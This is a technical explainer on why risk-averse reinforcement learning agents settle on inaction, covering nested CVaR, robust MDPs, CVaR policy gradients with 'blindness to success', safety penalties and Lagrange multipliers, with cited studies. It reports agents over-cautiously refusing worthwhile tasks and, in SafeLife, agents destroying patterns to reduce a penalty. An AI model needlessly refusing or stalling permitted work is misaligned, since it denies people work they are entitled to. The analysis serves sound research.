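Nested CVaR, also called iterated or dynamic CVaR, works backwards from the end. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of state s at step h as

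$$V_h(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V_{h+1}(s')\big) \right\}$$

where s′ is the random next state. At each step of the journey, the worst tenth of what could happen next consists entirely of losing 1. Nested CVaR therefore assumes a loss at all ten steps and values the journey at 5 − 10 = −5, so the robot stays. The chance of ten losses is one in ten billion.

The two objectives differ in how much an adversary can change the probabilities of outcomes. When CVaR at level 0.1 applies to the whole journey, the adversary can make any outcome up to ten times as likely. Under nested CVaR it can do this at every step, so over ten steps it can make a path up to ten billion times as likely. The robot therefore stays at any α below 0.2 under nested CVaR, but only at α below about 0.0018 when CVaR applies to the whole journey.

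In this example, nested CVaR is already as pessimistic as possible at a moderate-looking level α. For this to happen, α only has to be no larger than the probability of the worst next state, which here is 0.1. Du and colleagues study the limit as α approaches 0, where a minimum over every next state with nonzero probability replaces CVaR in the equation. This extends maximin from single choices to sequences of them. They call it worst-path reinforcement learning and trace it to a criterion that Matthias Heger proposed in 1994.

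There is still a serious argument for re-assessing risk. Suppose the delivery robot plans a hundred trips by applying CVaR at level 0.10 to their total. After each trip, it applies the same rule to the remaining trips and chooses between making all of them and stopping. With twelve trips left, carrying on is worth about +3. With eleven left, it is worth about −6, so the robot abandons a plan that it preferred at the start. Rigter calls this a lack of time-consistency. An agent generally has to remember how the run has gone so far to follow its original plan. With a nested objective, it needs only the current state and never changes its mind. In this case, though, a robot with a nested objective stays consistent by refusing even the first trip.

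Du and colleagues also defend nested CVaR on safety grounds. In their example, an unmanned helicopter has a small chance of a sensing or control failure at every moment. If it crashes near workers, a good total score on other flights doesn't make up for the harm, so the policy should ensure that a failure at any point would be survivable. They accept that CVaR of the total suits settings such as finance, where bad luck is costly but not fatal.

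By that distinction, nested CVaR is the wrong choice for the ten-step journey, where each loss is small. People who use a nested measure also rarely know what they are choosing. Su and colleagues note that its value depends on the order of the rewards in a way that is hard to predict. Marthe and colleagues say that it usually approximates the ordinary risk measure poorly, so a designer who picks α = 0.1 to target the worst tenth of runs may get a very different objective.

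Entropic risk avoids the conflict because applying it step by step gives the same answer as applying it once to the total. This also means that repeating a delivery doesn't make it more attractive. With β = 0.05, one delivery is worth −14.7 and a hundred independent deliveries are worth −1,470, so the robot stays in the depot in both cases.

### The worst model in every state

Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) show that nested CVaR is equivalent to a robust Markov decision process (*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*). For every state and action, an adversary, usually called nature, can multiply the probability of each next state by up to 1/α. Its choice in one state does not limit its choices in others.

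A set of models with this independence is called rectangular because it is a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the model for each state-action pair can vary independently of the others. In an s-rectangular set, the model can vary independently between states, but the models for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. Either way, the agent plans against the worst model in each state, even if no single model could be that bad everywhere.

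Suppose a drone must fly out and back to earn 10. The wind blows from the east or the west all day, but its direction is unknown. Flying into the wind causes an average of 6 in damage, and flying with it causes 1. The total is 7 whichever way the wind blows, so the trip is worth +3 under both models. But if the uncertainty set is rectangular, the worst case is a headwind in both directions, even though the wind can't reverse during the trip. The trip then appears to cause 12 in damage and be worth −2, so the drone stays on the ground.

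Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) make the same criticism in *Robust Markov Decision Process*. They say rectangular sets can be very conservative when the probabilities in different states depend on shared causes. Designers mostly accept this because rectangular sets make planning tractable. The agent can work backwards, solving a small worst-case problem in each state. With an arbitrary set of models, even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every large problem.

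One compromise is to set a budget, which limits how many estimates the agent assumes can be wrong. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) studies a model called Lightning Does Not Strike Twice, in which at most k parts of the problem can depart from their estimated values. In the ten-step journey, suppose the robot is now risk-neutral but unsure of the odds. It estimates the probability of a loss at each step as 0.1, but allows for it being as high as 0.6. With a rectangular set, it plans for 0.6 at every step, expects six losses and stays. With a budget of three bad steps, it expects 3 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.1 = 2.5 losses and goes. Staying looks better only if the budget is at least nine bad steps.

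The calculation is easy here because every step is alike, but problems with budgets are computationally hard in general. If the transition probabilities are uncertain, evaluating a fixed policy is again NP-hard. Wu and colleagues prove that with a budget of two, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any deterministic policy (one that doesn't randomise) guarantees a reward above zero. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable value.

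Some cases are still tractable. If only the rewards are uncertain, an efficient algorithm can find the best randomised policy. If both the agent and nature can respond to what has happened so far, the agent can again work backwards. But Wu and colleagues note that randomised policies are awkward where safety matters, since a car that behaves differently in identical situations is hard to certify and hard for pedestrians to predict.

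Goyal and Grand-Clement try another compromise. They model every transition probability as a fixed mixture of a few shared factors and optimize the policy for the worst-case values of those factors. They find the best robust policy efficiently, and in their experiments it beats the policy from an s-rectangular set both in the worst case and on the estimated model.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that rectangular sets are the only ones that allow working backwards in full generality. The factor model allows it only if rewards don't depend on the next state, and in that case it gives every policy the same worst-case value as the smallest rectangular set containing the factor model's set. The improvement in the earlier experiments therefore probably came from using a tighter set of models rather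 than from linking the states.

This limit is hard to escape because working backwards requires a single model that is worst for every state. In the drone example, neither wind is worst for both legs of the trip.

Another option is to change the objective from worst-case value to minimax regret. The delivery robot knows only that its crash probability is between 0.1% and 10%. Its largest possible regret is 1 if it goes (at a crash probability of 10%) and 9.89 if it stays (at 0.1%). It therefore goes under minimax regret, although worst-case planning over the same models keeps it in. Rigter considers minimax regret less conservative because the policy has to do nearly as well as possible under every model, rather than just do well under the worst one. However, minimax regret is harder to compute. The exact method Rigter reviews doesn't scale to large problems, and a common approximation is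 often poor.

### When every policy is worth minus infinity

In all of these cases, the objective at least ranks doing nothing against the alternatives. Entropic risk can also stop ranking policies altogether.

Suppose a task costs c per step, and after each step it continues with probability p. The number of steps N has no upper limit, though long runs are unlikely. The entropic value of the task depends on

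$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta c N}\right] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} (1-p)\,p^{\,n-1}\,e^{\beta c n}$$

Each term is $p\,e^{\beta c}$ times the one before. One more step is less likely by a factor of p, but its weight is greater by a factor of $e^{\beta c}$. The sum is finite only if the first effect wins, so that $p\,e^{\beta c} < 1$, or

$$\beta < \frac{1}{c}\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

For c = 1 and p = 0.9, the limit on β is about 0.105. The task takes ten steps on average, so a risk-neutral agent values it at −10. The value falls to about −13.4 at β = 0.05, −30.3 at β = 0.1, and −54.6 at β = 0.105. Above the limit, it is minus infinity. Su and colleagues use a one-state example of the same kind to prove that this can happen.

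If the agent can stay at home without penalty, it will do so well before reaching the limit. But suppose it is already stuck on a hillside, where every step carries a penalty of 1 whatever it does. If it tries to free itself, it has a 0.1 chance of succeeding at each step, compared with a 0.05 chance of someone coming to fetch it if it does nothing. Trying is better because it takes ten steps on average instead of twenty. When β is below 0.105, entropic risk also ranks trying higher. Above that, both policies are worth minus infinity, and the objective can't distinguish between them. The agent's choice then depends on how its code breaks ties or handles infinite numbers.

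Policy iteration, one of the standard algorithms that Su and colleagues adapt, has to start with a policy whose value is finite, and they say they have no practical way to find one.

Discounting future rewards is a common way to keep values finite. For a risk-neutral agent, a discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 0.9 probability of continuing. Su and colleagues show that this equivalence fails under risk aversion. In an example with a reward of −0.2 per step, both versions are worth −2 at β = 0. As β rises, the discounted value stays at −2, while the value with random stopping keeps falling. By the formula above, it reaches minus infinity at a β of about 0.53. Discounting avoids this only because it removes the uncertainty about how long the task will last.

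Discounting also makes an entropic agent less cautious over time, even when the risks stay the same. It shrinks later returns, which has the same effect as lowering β. Suppose the delivery robot has β = 0.05, a discount factor of 0.9 and the chance to make one identical trip per step. It refuses the first four trips and accepts every one from the fifth onwards, because by then the effective β has fallen to about 0.033, just under the threshold. Su and colleagues prove that without discounting, some policy that ignores the time step is optimal whenever the best achievable value is finite.

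Nested CVaR can diverge even more easily. In Su and colleagues' example, its value is minus infinity whenever α is at most the probability of continuing, because the adversary can then keep the task from ever ending. If that probability is 0.9, the value is minus infinity even at α = 0.9, which is barely risk-averse. This result contradicts an earlier published theorem.

Applying EVaR once to the total return avoids the problem. EVaR takes the highest value over all β, so it never has to use a β past the breakdown point. At α = 0.1, the task with a reward of −1 per step is worth about −47, which is bad but still comparable with other bad options.

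### When caution means doing more

Control engineers encountered this breakdown decades before reinforcement learning became popular. *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (Whittle, 1981) takes the standard problem of steering a system that random disturbances keep pushing off course, and replaces the expected cost with an exponential criterion like entropic risk. Costs grow with the square of the error and the effort, and disturbances follow a bell curve. Whittle showed that the best control is still a linear response to the state of the system.

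Here a single disturbance can make the objective infinite. If a disturbance w has variance σ² and adds a loss of hw²/2, its probability falls off like $e^{-w^2/2\sigma^2}$, while its weight in the objective grows like $e^{\beta h w^2/2}$. The objective is finite only if β is below 1/(hσ²). *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives the general condition and notes that the problem disappears if the system's movements are bounded.

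*Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) uses the field's term, "neurotic breakdown", for what happens past the limit, and notes that it can occur even if the cost of each step is always finite. The Stanford University lecture slides *Linear exponential quadratic regulator* state that every policy then has infinite cost.

Robust control gives another way to understand the limit. QuantEcon's *Robustness*, a lecture on methods that economists use when they don't trust their models, describes a malevolent player who picks the disturbances but is penalized θ for each unit of squared disturbance. (Lowering θ, like raising β, means more caution.) In the simplest version, a large disturbance w does damage of roughly Pw² and incurs a penalty of θw². If θ is above P, the player stops at some finite disturbance. If θ is below P, the damage grows faster than the penalty, so the damage has no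 limit and no response by the controller can contain it.

Below that point, greater risk aversion often makes these controllers use more effort. *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) simulates a robot in random gusts. As the risk parameter rises, the exponential controller holds the robot's state more tightly and uses more effort to do so. Near the breakdown point, the penalties for both error and effort become excessively large. An alternative controller, which limits risk through a separate constraint, stays well behaved at every setting and can match the exponential controller's error with less effort.

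This robot becomes more active because doing nothing would leave it exposed to the gusts. The delivery robot stays put because its designers assumed that nothing ever happens in the depot. If the depot flooded one day in fifty and each flood caused a loss of 100, staying would have a CVaR of −20 at level 0.10, compared with −1 for going, so the same aversion to risk would make the robot leave.

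## Why can training settle on inaction when a better policy exists?

Suppose the delivery robot can also take a slow footpath, where it can't crash and always earns +6. Under CVaR at level 0.05, the footpath is worth 6, staying in the depot is worth 0, and the road, with its 1% risk of a crash, is worth −12. The robot should take the footpath every time, but standard training can still leave it in the depot.

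### Learning only from the worst runs

The standard method is a policy gradient. The policy has adjustable parameters, written θ, that set the probability of each action. The training program runs the policy many times and shifts θ to make the actions that led to better returns more likely. To optimise CVaR, it learns from the worst α share of the runs and throws the rest away. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, give the update for a batch of N runs, which in the ordinary case is

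$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[R_i \le \hat q_\alpha]\,(R_i - \hat q_\alpha)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of run i, and $\hat q_\alpha$ is the α-quantile of the returns in the batch. The indicator **1** equals 1 for runs at or below that quantile and 0 otherwise. Moving θ in the direction of the last sum makes the actions in run i more likely.

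Suppose that early in training the robot stays put in 60% of runs, takes the footpath in 30% and takes the road in 10%. A batch of 400 runs has about 240 stays, 120 footpath deliveries and 40 road trips, and the worst 5% is 20 runs. About one batch in three includes a crash. The worst 20 runs in such a batch are mostly stays, so the quantile is 0. The crash has $R_i - \hat q_\alpha = -100$, so the update makes the road less likely. The stays have $R_i - \hat q_\alpha = 0$, so they contribute nothing to the update. The footpath deliveries are above the quantile, so the indicator removes them.

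The robot gradually stops taking the road, which is correct. After that, it stays in the depot in all of the worst 20 runs, so every term in the sum is 0 and learning stops. The robot still takes the footpath on roughly a third of its runs, but the update does not make it more likely to do so. If the designers then make the policy always take its most probable action, as Greenberg and colleagues do in their tests, the robot never leaves the depot.

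### Flat tails and blindness to success

Greenberg and colleagues call this kind of flat stretch a tail barrier. A policy has a β-tail barrier if the quantiles of its return are the same at every level from 0 to β, so the worst fraction β of its runs all have the same return. If β is larger than α, the true CVaR doesn't respond to small changes in the policy. Earlier analyses often missed the problem because they assumed continuous returns, where exact ties don't happen.

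A lucky batch could still rescue the agent, if it had so few of the tied runs that better ones got into the worst α share. Greenberg and colleagues define "blindness to success" as the absence of any such luck. Over n training steps, the α-quantile of the batch never rises above the β-quantile that the policy had at the start. They prove that, given a β-tail barrier with β > α,

$$P(\text{no blindness}) \le n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

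For batches of 400 runs, α = 0.05, a barrier of 0.25 and a million training steps, the probability of escape is below one in ten million. An average batch has 100 runs on the barrier, and escape requires a batch with fewer than 20. Bigger batches make escape less likely because the share of runs on the barrier stays closer to its average.

The deadlock depends on the bad runs being tied. If they differed a little, the agent could learn to avoid the worst of them, though it would still ignore its successes.

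### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues tested this in a small maze with a target worth 16 points. The agent loses 1 point per step, up to a maximum of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of runs, a guard takes an amount that averages 32 points but can be much larger. Crossing the zone therefore loses 6.4 points on average, so a risk-neutral agent should take the short path. But in the worst 5% of crossings, the guard takes about 76 points on average, so a longer path that avoids the guard has a better CVaR at level 0.05.

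At the start of training, about 70% of runs took the short path and 10% took the long one. The standard method soon learned to avoid the guard, and by about the fifteenth batch as many as half of the runs took the long path. Those successful runs were never among the worst 5%, so they didn't affect the policy. After about ten batches, the worst 5% were mostly runs that reached neither the target nor the guard, with an identical return of −32, and the gradient was zero. At one point as many as 90% of all runs ended this way. Greenberg and colleagues counted these runs directly, though their label "stay" includes wandering around as well as standing still.

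This result also holds without the 32-point limit on step costs. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) removed the limit because it makes wandering forever score better on CVaR than taking the short path. Without it, wandering for a whole run costs about 160, which is far worse than the short path's CVaR of about −54. The standard method still failed to produce a policy that reached the goal in any of six training runs.

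Blindness to success can also produce milder over-caution. In another of Greenberg and colleagues' tests, an agent decides how many servers to pay for when a website has rare surges in demand. The standard method kept eight running at all times. A repaired version kept five and added more when a surge came. Its cost was 33% lower on average and 17% lower in the worst 1% of runs, so the extra servers weren't worthwhile even for a very risk-averse operator.

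### Making the good runs count

That repaired version combines two changes. It starts with α at 1, so that every run counts, and lowers α to the target over the first 80% of training. It also learns which conditions lead to the worst returns and creates them more often, for example by making the guard appear more frequently. In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when both changes were used. With only the gradual lowering of α, it learned the short path, and by the time α was low enough to discourage that choice, it had stopped trying the long one. With only the targeted sampling, it still failed to learn from its successful runs.

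The combination also helped in a simulated driving task, where a car must follow an erratic driver closely without colliding. It cut the penalty in the worst 1% of runs by 28% compared with the other methods. The standard method kept the car too far back and did worse on CVaR than an agent that ignored risk. But the repair requires designers to control at least some of the training conditions. That is easy in a simulator and sometimes possible on real roads, where they can choose when and where to collect data. The schedule for lowering α is also only a rule of thumb.

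Mead and colleagues don't need that control. They keep every run, reduce any return above a cap c to c, and maximise the average:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\min(G, c)]$$

They prove that if c is the α-quantile of the return under the best CVaR policy, then any policy that maximises this average also maximises CVaR. For the delivery robot, the right cap is 6, which makes the footpath worth 6, the road 4.94 (0.99 × 6 − 1) and staying 0. The footpath is now the best option, and the successful deliveries that the old method discarded make the robot more likely to choose it.

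Nobody knows the right cap until they know the best policy, so Mead and colleagues estimate the cap from the current policy as training goes on. For a robot that mostly stays at the depot, the estimate is 0, and with that cap the footpath ties with staying at the depot. They therefore set a minimum for the cap, usually slightly above the CVaR of doing nothing. A minimum of 1 would be enough for the robot, since the footpath would then be worth 1, staying 0 and the road −0.01.

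This assumes that some policy beats doing nothing, which they think should be true of any task where risk aversion is interesting. If no policy does, the minimum can do harm. Without the footpath, the robot's best policy is to stay, but with a minimum cap of 5 it would value the road at +3.95 and go out.

In the maze without the limit on step costs, all six runs with return capping found the best CVaR policy. Mead and colleagues also tried a stronger version of the standard method, based on the training algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Two of its six runs found the best policy, one took the short path and three never learned to reach the goal.

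In one betting game, an agent has 16 tokens and six chances to bet, each with a 0.8 chance of winning. When the standard method trained it to maximise CVaR at level 0.2, the agent learned to bet nothing, which gave a CVaR close to zero. Staking an eighth of its tokens each time would have given a CVaR of about +1.2. Return capping found a policy that beat betting nothing.

But return capping is sensitive to the minimum. In a simulated moon landing, a minimum based on doing nothing didn't work reliably. Mead and colleagues had to use the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy instead, which took an extra 400,000 steps of training to obtain.

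A newer repair changes how the program estimates the gradient and leaves the objective alone. CVaR is the average of the quantiles from 0 to α, so Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, maximise a weighted sum of two expressions for the same quantity:

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{u \sim U[0,\alpha]}\left[F_G^{-1}(u)\right]$$

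For the part with weight ω, a neural network learns to predict the quantiles of the future return from each state. It can learn from every step of every run, including the good runs, so the program still has something to learn from when the tail is flat. Designers can shrink ω to zero late in training.

In ten training runs per method on a version of the maze, the standard method never learned a reasonable policy, while the quantile method quickly settled on the long path. Return capping earned high returns but didn't always settle on the long path. The comparison may be unfair to return capping, because Luo and Delage used the theoretically correct cap. Mead and colleagues had found that using this value as the minimum cap worked badly in their mazes, where the agent learned the short path and stuck to it. Luo and Delage also leave open whether their quantile updates always converge from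 an arbitrary starting policy, so the evidence for the quantile method is mostly experimental.

### Penalties that are too big for a beginner

Many designers subtract a large penalty for accidents and maximise the average instead of using a risk measure. A penalty that suits a skilled agent can still paralyse one that is learning. Suppose the delivery robot can only take the road or stay at the depot, and it crashes on 20% of its early trips because it hasn't learned to steer. With a crash at −100, going is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the robot settles on staying at the depot before it has learned to steer. With a crash at −30, going is worth +2 even for a beginner, and the robot keeps practising.

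In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) measured how penalties for side effects changed an agent's behaviour. Their grid world uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. In one task, the agent has to remove unwanted patterns and then leave the level, while devices called spawners keep creating new cells at random. During training, the agent receives a penalty for every cell that differs from its starting state, even if the agent didn't cause the change. They averaged their results over 100 levels, with ten attempts at each.

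| Penalty per cell | Share of task done | Steps taken (limit about 1,000) | Damage to fragile patterns | Change to random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At a penalty of 0.5, the agent still does most of the task but hardly ever leaves the level. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that spawners cause large penalties soon after a level begins, which discourages the agent from starting another. While it stays, the agent destroys the randomly growing patterns, because that brings the board closer to its starting state. At a penalty of 1.5, it has almost no effect on anything. (Randomness alone produces a score of about 0.1 in the last column.) Wainwright and Eckersley describe the agents as tending towards inaction at large penalties, but they measured completed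 tasks and side effects, not how often an agent stood still.

The agents did even worse on a task where they only had to find the exit. The share that reached it fell from 64.0% with no penalty to 6.7% at a penalty of 0.1 and 3.4% at 0.2. Yet the penalty didn't reduce damage to fragile patterns. Some of these failures may have come from poor navigation, since the agents had no memory and could get caught in loops.

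In levels without spawners, the same kind of penalty was much less harmful. With the penalty at 1.0, the agent completed 0.70 of the removal task instead of 0.76, and damage fell from 0.27 to 0.19. So part of the problem was that the penalty counted changes the agent hadn't caused.

### The smallest penalty that still secures safety

If large penalties slow learning and small ones allow accidents, designers need to know how small a penalty can be. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, work this out for tasks that end either in a safe state or in an unsafe one. Their answer, called the Minmax penalty, is

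$$\bar R = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards for a step. D is the longest average finishing time among policies that eventually finish. C measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. Each pair of policies has a starting state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest of these maximum differences across all pairs.

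An unsafe policy can gain at most about $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D$ in ordinary rewards, and it raises the chance of an accident by at least $C$ somewhere. If the penalty for an accident is larger than the first quantity divided by the second, the unsafe policy is worse overall. For example, if the reward for each step is between −1 and 0, the slowest policy takes 20 steps, and $C$ is 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 40. If $C$ is 0.05, it has to exceed 400.

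Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that with any penalty larger than their formula gives, the best policy minimises the chance of an unsafe ending. They also state that any smaller penalty gives an unsafe policy, but this can't be true in general, because an agent will take the safe route with no extra penalty if it is also the quickest. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that is always large enough.

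The theory doesn't rule out over-caution, either. An agent that minimises the chance of an accident will accept a detour of any length for even a tiny reduction in risk. The theory avoids paralysis by assuming that any policy that might never finish has a value of minus infinity. That assumption doesn't hold for a parked delivery robot with a return of 0.

C and D are hard to calculate, so the agent estimates the penalty as it learns, from the gap between the lowest and highest values it has predicted for any state. This estimate can grow but never shrink, so one wild prediction early in training could make the penalty permanently too large.

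In a small grid world with a pool of lava, penalties that were too small led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty gave a good balance. In a harder simulation, a robot had to reach a goal, and hitting an obstacle ended the attempt. Over ten training runs, the estimated penalty greatly reduced collisions and the robot still learned to reach the goal, though it earned less reward than riskier agents. A penalty designed to put safety first therefore didn't cause paralysis in these experiments.

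### Weights that adjust themselves

Designers who set a limit b on expected cost don't have to choose a penalty by hand. The program adjusts the weight on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. The agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C]$, where C is now the cost of a run, and after each batch the program updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta(\hat C - b)\}$$

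Here Ĉ is the average cost in the batch and η is a step size. The multiplier rises when Ĉ is above the limit and falls when it is below.

A tight cost limit makes the multiplier λ rise much faster than it falls. Suppose the delivery robot again has only the road and the depot, a crash counts as a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.001. The best policy is to go on a random tenth of runs. While the robot goes every time, its average cost is 0.01 and the multiplier rises by 0.009η per batch. While it stays, the multiplier falls by only 0.001η per batch. Once λ passes 890, staying looks better than going. If the policy takes ten more batches to change, the multiplier needs 90 batches of staying to return to 890. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary moment will probably get a robot that never leaves. With a limit of 0, the multiplier can never fall.

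But tight limits don't always lead to inaction. In the same obstacle task, Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran two well-known constrained algorithms, one of which uses a Lagrange multiplier, with a cost limit of 0. Both learned to rush for rewards over short, risky runs and kept colliding at a fairly high rate. The arithmetic for the delivery robot shows how overshoot can lead to inaction, but in this experiment the multiplier didn't make the agent cautious enough.

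Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, raise or lower a similar weight on safety and let the agent use a policy only if it passes a safety test. In their main simulation, a car has to cross a junction without hitting another car. The program learns a model of how the cars move and uses it to estimate each policy's chance of avoiding a collision. If the estimated chance is 90% or less, the program blocks the policy, raises the weight and tries again. If the policy is comfortably safe, the program lowers the weight.

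They also trained the car with fixed weights, using 48 training runs for each setting. A weight of 1 led to 614 collisions in 720 attempts, and a weight of 10 led to 32. Doubling the weight to 20 made the car less safe, with 81 collisions. The adjustable weight led to 30 collisions in 526 attempts, with a lower average cost than the weight of 10.

In one of the 48 runs with the adjustable weight, no policy passed the test after 20 rounds, so the car never made an attempt. This is an observed case of paralysis in the strict sense. Since the program found acceptable policies in the other 47 runs, the likely cause was a failed search or a poor model, rather than a task with no safe solution. The formula for the safety term also mattered. In a separate test, the program failed to find an acceptable policy in 4 of 32 runs when it used the logarithm of the probability of staying safe, and in none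 of 32 when it used the probability itself. The two terms have the same maximum on their own, but the logarithm was harder to optimise in combination with the reward.

The other tasks gave examples of lost performance without paralysis. Polymenakos and colleagues had a program heat one room to 20°C without letting a neighbouring room go above 20.5°C. A fixed weight and the adjustable weight both prevented every violation, but the average temperature error was 1.24 with the fixed weight and 0.95 with the adjustable one (with much variation between runs), so the fixed weight was probably over-cautious. For a simulated swimming robot, raising a fixed weight from 1 to 10 cut the best return from 10.63 to 4.80 and the number of time steps with a violation from about 59 to 1. That trade-off might be worthwhile if a violation would break the robot. These results don't show how often the car or the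 swimmer stood still.

### Pessimism about a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from records of what others did. Because it can't try actions for itself, it might choose one just because a few lucky records made it look good. A common safeguard is pessimism under uncertainty, which values each action at the bottom of its plausible range. If that range is wider than the evidence warrants, the agent may reject an action that its data support.

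Suppose the delivery robot has a log of 100 road trips, 99 successful and one that ended in a crash. The average return is 8.9, and the robot knows that staying is worth exactly 0. One standard way to get a lower bound uses only the number of trips and the gap between the best and worst possible returns, which is 110. With 95% confidence, it gives

$$8.9 - 110\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 100}} \approx -4.6$$

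Under this bound, the robot stays, and it would go only if the log held at least 229 trips with the same average. A bound that uses the spread of the recorded returns is much narrower. Two standard errors below the average is about +6.7, so under that bound the robot goes.

The narrow bound can miss rare crashes. If crashes happen on 1% of trips, there is a 37% chance that 100 trips will include none. The log would then show an average of 10 with no spread, and a program using the narrow bound would treat the road as perfectly safe. Some extra pessimism is therefore justified. In longer tasks, though, if a program subtracts a safety margin at every step, the margins add up, much as nested CVaR assumes bad luck at every step, and their total can easily outweigh the benefit of acting.

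### Is the agent stuck or just cautious?

The most reliable way to check whether an inactive agent has missed a better policy is to score another policy by the agent's own objective, which needs no further training. In the betting game, staking an eighth of the tokens has a higher CVaR than betting nothing, so the agent that bets nothing hasn't found the best policy. If nobody can find a policy that scores higher, doing nothing may be optimal, but only an exact calculation can confirm it.

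A designer can also restart training from a policy known to be good. If the agent keeps that policy and it scores better than inaction, the earlier training got stuck. But the starting policy has to be good by the risk-averse objective. Greenberg and colleagues report that starting from a risk-neutral policy only encouraged their agent to take the short path past the guard.

An agent can keep its starting policy whether or not a better one exists. If the delivery robot starts out always taking the footpath, every run returns 6, so the tail is flat, the gradient is zero and the robot keeps taking the footpath. If it starts out always staying in the depot, every run returns 0, and it stays there for the same reason. The gradient is zero in both cases, so only the scores show that the footpath is better. If engineers closed the footpath, the robot in the depot would still have a flat tail and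 a zero gradient, but staying would then be its best policy.

Repeating the training with different random seeds can also help detect stuck runs. When Mead and colleagues ran the PPO-based method six times in the same maze, the runs ended in three kinds of result with different scores, so some must have been stuck. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that none are stuck, since all six runs of the standard method failed.

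The SafeLife agents are harder to diagnose. Wainwright and Eckersley say that agents that ran out of time had become "too conservative or too inept" to finish. When spawners are present, leaving a level brings new penalties, so staying might earn the most reward in training. Scoring a careful human player by the same penalised reward would be a good way to check.

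## Why does a cautious learner fail to find out that it was wrong?

A robot that learns on the job decides which data it collects, unlike one that learns from a fixed log. If it overrates the road, it keeps driving there, and bad trips bring its estimate down. If it underrates the road, like the robot that crashed on its third trip, it stops driving there and misses the good trips that would bring its estimate back up.

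Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too. They show that learners who simply repeat what has worked become biased against risky and unfamiliar options. This bias doesn't require a dislike of risk or change, which is the usual explanation for why people and organisations often avoid them.

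### Giving up on a good option

Suppose an option gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, while the alternative always gives 0. The option's average reward is +0.4 per try. A learner keeps choosing it until the total reward from it falls below zero, then never chooses it again.

Let x be the probability that the total ever falls one point below its current level. The next try may lose, which does it at once. Or the next try may win, and then the total has to fall two points, which has a probability of x². So

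$$x = 0.3 + 0.7x^2$$

The solutions are 1 and 3/7, and 3/7 is the right one because the total tends to rise. About 43% of learners therefore abandon the better option, most of them after a single try. The same rule would make every learner eventually quit an option that won only 30% of the time.

A learner with a pessimistic or optimistic starting belief behaves as if it had already lost or won a few points.

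| Starting total | Chance of abandoning an option that wins 70% of the time | Points lost before quitting an option that wins 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 0 |
| 0 | 43% | 1 |
| +1 | 18% | 2 |
| +2 | 8% | 3 |
| +5 | 0.6% | 6 |

A learner that starts at −1 never tries the option. If someone makes it try the option once, it still has a 60% chance of abandoning it, because it quits immediately after a loss and may quit later after a win.

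The last column shows the downside of optimism. Denrell and March find the same trade-off with other protections. Learners that adapt slowly, imprecisely or forgetfully are more willing to take up risky and new activities, but they also persist longer with options that really are poor.

### Sampling less is enough

A firm that has had bad luck with graduates of one university might hire fewer of them rather than stop hiring them altogether. Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this milder reaction still produces a bias.

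In his example, an option's payoffs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then ten more times if the average is positive, but only once more if it is negative. The learner's expected final average is −0.141, and just over 58% of learners finish below zero, because the later samples dilute early good luck much more than early bad luck. The expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17, after a first average of +1, but −2/3 after a first average of −1.

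Denrell proves that the final average is too low for any distribution of payoffs, provided that a higher early average always leads to more samples. (Learners that sample more after bad results are biased the other way.)

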